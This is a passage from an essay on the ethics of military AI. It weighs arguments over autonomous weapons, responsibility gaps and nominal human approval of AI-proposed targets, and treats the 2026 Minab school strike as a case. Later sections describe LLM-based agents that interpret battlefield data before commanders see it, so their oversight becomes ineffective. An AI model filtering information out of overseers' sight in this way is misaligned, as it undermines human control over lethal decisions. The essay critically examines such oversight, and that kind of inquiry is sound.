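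Much depends on whether the machine or its user does the killing. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) defends a similar argument about respect for the enemy, but admits that its strongest form requires us to see the robot as the killer. He thinks that if the robot is only a person's means of killing, what counts as respect becomes largely a matter of convention. Skerker and colleagues agree that simple weapons are mere tools, but they object to future machines that would select people to attack without being moral agents. Such machines might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do by making fewer factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and fewer practical ones, such as reacting too late.

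The contract between combatants is also imaginary. If soldiers could choose the rules in advance, many might prefer to face a machine that was less likely to shoot them after they surrendered. Skerker and colleagues would answer that nobody can give a machine permission to kill, even if he wanted to. That makes the soldier's preference irrelevant to whether the enemy has respected him, which is hard to accept in a theory that models permission to kill on consent. The three philosophers want to explain why many people find killing by robots grotesque, and they do not claim to have settled the matter. One of them does not think being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

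### Arkin's case for machines

Arkin compares machines with soldiers as they actually behave. He does not expect autonomous weapons to be perfectly ethical, but he is convinced they can behave more ethically than human soldiers. His best reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. At a checkpoint, it could let an approaching car come much closer than a frightened soldier would, and if the driver turned out to be a bomber, the army would lose a machine rather than a soldier.

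Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster and to be free of anger. They could avoid "scenario fulfillment," in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes crew's mistake. Robots working beside soldiers could also report the soldiers' misconduct.

To show how much room for improvement there is, Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in the Iraq war:

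| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Reported mistreating noncombatants | About 10% | About 10% |
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a unit member for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
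| Faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

Well over a third of both groups said torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to obtain important information about insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's view that emotion contributes to such abuse.

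These answers are disturbing, but they are weak evidence about decisions to kill. The survey defined "mistreatment" as unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging property. Those who "did not agree" that they would report a killing may include undecided respondents. Poor leadership may also explain some of the results, since about one marine in three and more than one soldier in four did not agree that their superiors had clearly forbidden such mistreatment.

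The survey also covers only humans, not the robots they are being compared with. Arkin called his work on ethical robots very preliminary, and said that telling combatants from noncombatants was among the problems still to be solved. His point about self-protection is stronger, but it does not require the robot to be autonomous. Riesen makes a similar case for machines that can risk using nonlethal force, and concedes that it applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles. A person operating a robot from a safe distance can also let the car come closer, as long as the communications link holds.

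### Atrocity without anger

Removing anger would not remove the kind of killing that worries Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They argue that some of the worst violence in history was calm and systematic:

- **The Second Boer War.** British forces swept the country in drives organized like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded guerrillas, and cleared civilians from the land.
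- **Nazi camps.** The SS sorted prisoners into categories, marked them with colored triangles and destroyed them as members of a class.
- **Vietnam.** The US defense secretary Robert McNamara, a former car executive, ran the war by numbers. The count of enemy dead became a measure of success, which encouraged troops to treat anyone in loose black clothing as an enemy.
- **American drone strikes.** The program began with confirmed senior terrorists, but its standards slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery was "becoming too easy."

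Renic and Schwarz see a common process in autonomous weapons and genocide, though they do not equate the two. In both, they argue, a system assigns people to a category and then acts on the category, so details that might have saved someone no longer count. A weapon that identifies enemies by statistical patterns works this way by design. Using it also weakens its operators' moral agency, for the reasons Kelman gave in his account of massacres.

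Arkin could reply that people chose all these policies, and that a robot programmed to obey the law would not have carried them out. He lists many motives for killing civilians, from revenge to the belief that it will help win the war, and says that machines need not have any of them. He is right about revenge, but a government that thinks killing civilians is useful can write that aim into the weapon's targeting rules, and the weapon will feel no pity to slow it down. The history therefore shows that dispassion is not a safeguard in itself, but it leaves open whether a law-abiding army would kill more civilians with autonomous weapons than without them.

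### Sparing soldiers moral injury

Another argument for autonomous weapons is that they would protect the people who would otherwise do the killing. Strawser argued in 2010 that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, and used this principle to defend remotely piloted drones. Riesen extends the principle to psychological and moral risk. He argues that if an autonomous weapon complied with the laws of war as well as a human-operated one, a state should use it to spare young soldiers trauma and guilt.

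Riesen supports this by comparing two ways to decide on a drone strike that would kill three civilians. One commander could decide alone, or a panel of eleven commanders, ethicists and civilians could vote. If both would wrongly approve the strike, Riesen prefers the panel because each member would bear less guilt than the lone commander. He compares guilt to pain, arguing that it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred.

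Guilt and pain are both bad for the person who feels them, but guilt can also make a commander examine the next target more carefully, which the comparison between them overlooks. Riesen answers that spreading responsibility cannot make a machine careless, though it could still make the machine's designers and commanders careless.

*A Taste of Armageddon*, by Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, weighs moral injury against the moral deskilling that Vallor fears. It treats both as damage to character that a just society should try to prevent. Autonomous weapons could in principle reduce moral injury by relieving soldiers of killing, but they could also make deskilling worse. Later writers have cited the article in support of replacing soldiers, although its summary calls the trade-offs "problematic." Considering both harms together is useful because an army could lower its rate of moral injury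 by producing soldiers who no longer noticed moral wrongs.

AI weapons might not prevent moral injury. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, suggests that operators may feel responsible for what a machine does under their authority. A company commander cannot control when each marine fires, but still feels responsible if one of them kills unlawfully. Soldiers also grow attached to the robots they work with. An operator who watches her drone kill a family and fails to stop it could suffer moral injury even though she did not choose the target. Alexander offers this as theory, and researchers would need to study operators to find out how common it is.

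### Ramos's mistake

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. As he recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

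He now opposes letting machines make such decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He also concedes that AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009.

The incident weakens the case for human judgment, because Ramos was wrong even though he was experienced, his men were elite and every source agreed. In Skerker and colleagues' terms, his mistake was factual rather than moral; he wanted to shoot the enemy but was misinformed about who was there. Machines may well get better at avoiding such mistakes. But a machine relying on the same reports would probably have fired too, so what Ramos needed was better information, which a decision-support system could have given him without taking over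 the decision.

Ramos's case is better evidence of what it means to answer for a decision. He did not blame the snipers or the intercepts, and 17 years later he was still explaining what he had done. The wounded men had a person to face, and a machine could not have taken his place. But a commander who had sent an autonomous weapon up the ridge could also have sincerely said that the decision was his. Ramos's honesty shows why armies need people who own their decisions, but not that those people must make the last decision before the shot.

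### Taking orders from a machine

Friendly fire of the kind Ramos ordered is one reason Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect armies to put AI in charge of soldiers. The defense analyst Paul Scharre had popularized the "centaur," a team in which a human directs a machine. Sparrow and Henschke think the "minotaur," in which a machine directs humans, is more likely in land and naval warfare. AI is already good at tracking enemies and ranking targets, while robots struggle with mud, rubble and loading guns. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with software telling people what to collect and where to find it.

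Soldiers would receive advice from an AI system with more information about the battlefield than they had. Anyone who ignored the advice would put comrades at risk, so in time it would have the force of an order, even if no general had declared it one.

Sparrow and Henschke consider two objections to letting machines command soldiers. One comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as tools, and it is hard to see how a machine could respect the people it sends to die. The other comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they live under arbitrary power. A machine cannot take part in the exchange of reasons that might make its power less arbitrary. But human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes and sometimes send them to their deaths for reasons the soldiers would not accept. Sparrow and Henschke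 conclude that command by machines may not be very different from command by people, although they still feel that something is wrong with it.

When a soldier simply obeys, it makes little difference whether her orders come from a machine or a person. The machine has authority only because a human superior told her to follow it, and Huntington's ideal soldier would obey a lawful order from either just as quickly.

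If a soldier objects to an order because there are children in the building, an officer can understand why that matters, withdraw the order and later admit that it was wrong. A machine can respond only if its designers made children a factor in its calculations. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast interview featuring Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Sparrow imagines a soldier at a checkpoint who explains her presence by saying, "A computer told me to be here." He doubts that this would win over the people of an occupied country, and adds that a computer cannot stand trial or explain a death to a grieving family.

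A soldier commanded by an AI would still have a duty to refuse manifestly illegal orders, but she would find it harder to recognize them if the AI held most of the information. Henschke thinks armies could teach soldiers when to question an AI's commands, as they once learned to teach the laws of war. Sparrow points to airlines, which train crews to consider that their instruments may be wrong.

A soldier in a minotaur team still holds the rifle, so she can choose not to fire, a choice that an autonomous weapon eliminates. She can spare the man in the bath if the system lets her see a man and not just a marked position, and if her superiors do not punish her for letting him go.

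## Accountability when a machine recommends and a person approves

A soldier with a rifle can choose not to fire, so others can fairly ask her why she fired. When an autonomous weapon picks the target, it is less clear whom to ask. When software recommends a target and a person approves it, others can always ask that person, who may have had little influence over what happened.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

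A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone, because no person had enough control or foresight. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft flown by AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that killing these men will frighten others. A human pilot who did this could face trial for a war crime. Sparrow looks for someone to answer in the pilot's place and rules out each candidate:

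1. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case the responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. A system that learns from experience will also do things its makers could not predict. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we do not blame for what their grown children do.
2. The commander already answers for ordinary weapons that go astray. But the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less the commander determines who dies, and the less fair it is to blame her.
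3. The machine cannot suffer, so nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because we owe at least that to the people we kill. He concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon if no one could answer for the deaths it caused. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can decide to kill but are not fully responsible for it, and whom their officers cannot fully control.

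The argument applies only to a machine that is independent enough to be outside its makers' control but not enough of a moral agent to bear blame. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles within limits its crew has set is not such a machine.

Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command. A general who sends untrained troops into a crowded city is responsible for that choice even though she shoots nobody. A commander can likewise be responsible for deploying a weapon she does not understand, setting its limits badly, or leaving it switched on after its first mistake.

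This reply works whenever someone could have foreseen the harm, but it does not cover a careful commander whose well-tested weapon makes a freak error. She might accept responsibility anyway, as Ramos did for the two wounded Rangers, but that would not show that she deserved the blame. Armies already accept that some accidents are no one's fault, such as when a missile's fin breaks in flight, and a state can still admit what happened and compensate the families. A responsibility gap therefore remains, but it is narrower than Sparrow suggests.

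### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will be blamed for the failures of automated systems they barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares these operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and reacted wrongly. Much of the public discussion focused on pilot error, but automation had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand. Vallor sees the same danger in supervisors who never learned the work, and Flight 447 shows that the supervisor can also take the blame.

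Elish's argument implies that armies can achieve only so much by naming a responsible person for every system. If the soldier at the checkpoint has four seconds to stop a gun from firing, a rule that always holds her responsible gives investigators someone to punish but doesn't make the driver any safer. Responsibility should depend on how much control a person had, and in her case whoever set the four-second limit had most of it.

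In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Schwarz argues that official talk of responsibility has become too narrow. She objects that work on "responsible AI" mostly concerns how a system can comply with the laws of war, since an army can comply with the law and still act wrongly. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to other people, including those whom force is used against. An official who treats responsibility as a property to design into a product can forget that relationship, and doesn't have to ask whether the product makes war more likely or more violent.

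She is right that a certificate of compliance is no answer to a grieving parent. But the legal duties are more demanding than the slogan suggests. They require attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and an army that took this duty seriously would avoid many of the deaths that concern her.

### When approval becomes nominal

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The department does not specify what level is appropriate or require a human in the loop. People who authorize or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Because the policy concerns weapon systems, it provides little guidance on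 software that compiles a list of targets for a person to approve.

Such approval can become nominal, with a person formally agreeing to each attack without being able to judge it. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets for the first day of a war, and that 20 reviewers work 12 hours each. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target if nobody takes a break. If 100 of the targets are difficult and need two hours each, those take 200 hours, and the other 900 get less than three minutes each. To divide their time this way, the reviewers would also have to know in advance which targets were difficult.

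More time would help reviewers only if they could check the system's recommendation against other evidence. The West Point cadets who resisted wrong advice could compare it with a picture of the aircraft. A reviewer who sees only the system's own summary could study it for hours and still miss an error in the data behind it.

The scale in this example is realistic. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

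Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that newer systems, agents built on large language models, could make human judgment ineffective even when reviewers have time. These agents can plan a task, use other tools and revise the plan as they go. A commander might tell one in plain language that a hostage is on one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent decides which sensors to redirect and which reports to trust. If radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 mph and a camera shows 38, the agent may conclude that both are tracking the same vehicle. If a drone sees four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy," it may treat the mismatch as a clue.

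The agent has already interpreted the data by the time the commander sees a result. The commander can reject the agent's conclusion but does not know what it ignored. Davidovic therefore thinks some of these agents, particularly those that combine battlefield data or manage a battle, are incompatible with international proposals that require human judgment. She considers a ban on them but rejects it as unrealistic.

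Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents, but the Pentagon promised in its January 2026 AI strategy to develop them for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Commanders have always depended on staff officers to filter and interpret information, but a commander can question a staff officer, who can later explain what he left out. An agent can also produce an explanation, but the commander would need some way to tell whether it was accurate. Traditional files can cause a similar problem, because the people who interpreted the data may have left years ago.

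### The strike on Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Iranian state media gave a total of 168.

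The building was once part of a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that satellite images show a fence went up, watchtowers disappeared and a sports field was added between 2013 and 2016. Video and missile fragments point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in the war.

The New York Times (2026) first reported, on March 11, that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* credits the newspaper with the report. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, had relied on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the school as part of the base.

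The evidence for American responsibility and outdated data is strong, although the government has not formally accepted blame. President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the United States had done it, and later acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake was possible. The Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) reported that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base." Even if he was right about the base, a functioning school beside military buildings is still a civilian object.

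Much of the reporting on what happened inside the military relies on unnamed officials. According to the Los Angeles Times, as cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The same article mentions that the Defense Intelligence Agency was responding to Bloomberg, which suggests that Bloomberg did the original reporting. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before and that the people who developed targets did not know.

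People looked at the building several more times without correcting the database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the day or two before the strike. It is unclear whether they compared new satellite images with old ones, or whether CENTCOM used an optional procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target.

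The most serious allegation is in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, where Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency," in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If this is correct, commanders chose to make the approval a formality.

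### AI's part in the mistake

Accounts of AI's role conflict. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said analysts had caused the error by missing changes in the images and public information about the school. The base was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, while AI at the time mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Officials quoted by the New York Times also thought human error was the likely cause.

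Just Security, however, cites reports that investigators were examining whether AI tools had repeated the old label or failed to flag it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, supported almost all US strikes in Iran. Maven uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that CENTCOM had declined to discuss whether AI had a role in the school strike.

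These accounts can be reconciled. People could have entered the wrong label, and software could then have passed it to commanders in a format that made it look recently checked. No public evidence shows that this happened, or that AI chose the school. The evidence that haste played a part is stronger, because Cohen's sources said that the decision to bypass the warnings contributed directly to the strike. But more time alone might not have been enough, since earlier reviews had also left the database uncorrected.

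Some targeting experts want more AI as a result. A program could compare each target with public maps and flag anything that looks like a school so that a person can check it. This seems worth doing, and it would leave the decision with people. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings and went ahead, and they could ignore a new one too.

### Who could answer for it

Minab does not fit Sparrow's description of a responsibility gap, because many people had some control and one analyst had noticed the truth. The difficulty is establishing what each person knew and assigning blame accordingly.

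A war crimes case would be hard to bring because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires prosecutors to show that someone intentionally attacked civilians. A person who sincerely believes that a school is a barracks lacks that intent. Dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge, according to Just Security. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. CNN's account would strengthen such a case, although a warning that data are old does not identify a particular building as a school.

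This offense applies only to people in uniform. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection office had stopped its work on updating lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike, a former branch chief told the Associated Press. An official told The Intercept (2026) that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. It is unproven whether those cuts contributed to the strike. If they did, a court-martial could punish a targeting officer and leave the people who removed her safeguards unpunished, much as Elish would predict.

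Nobody outside the government can yet judge how to divide the blame. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an investigation report in April, but CENTCOM did not release it. By early July, the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a major strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace this review, and that the delay was needed because the failures went back years. In July, about two dozen senators demanded the findings in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They wrote that the reported death toll would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

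Bloomberg reported on October 15 that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Minab school report would stay closed until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department took responsibility in less than a month.

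### Who controls the expertise

Accountability also depends on whether soldiers understand the systems they use. In *Trusting AI* (2023), published by the US Army War College, Anthony Pfaff and colleagues warn that armies could lose part of their jurisdiction to outsiders. The US government controlled the expertise needed to build the atomic bomb, but most AI expertise is in companies and universities. The military also cannot leave AI to a few specialists, because nearly everyone will use it. An officer who cannot explain a system's output must defer to someone who can, and will struggle to answer for the consequences. Pfaff and colleagues fear the public would then trust the military less. They want the army to make knowledge of AI and data part of its professional expertise.

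Armies have long relied on outside engineers, and a pilot is still a professional even if she cannot design a jet engine. A targeting system is different because it recommends whom to attack, a judgment that the military profession claims as its own. In Huntington's terms, officers could keep their corporate body and their duty to society while losing the expertise that justified both.

A profession can also lose expertise through neglect. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people for it in 2017. The military had therefore lost some of its ability to check targets before the current AI systems arrived.

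The military profession can be left out of disputes over who sets limits on AI, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Huntington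 would have sided with elected civilians over a supplier, but he left the use of force to officers' expert judgment, and this dispute was between a company and the government.
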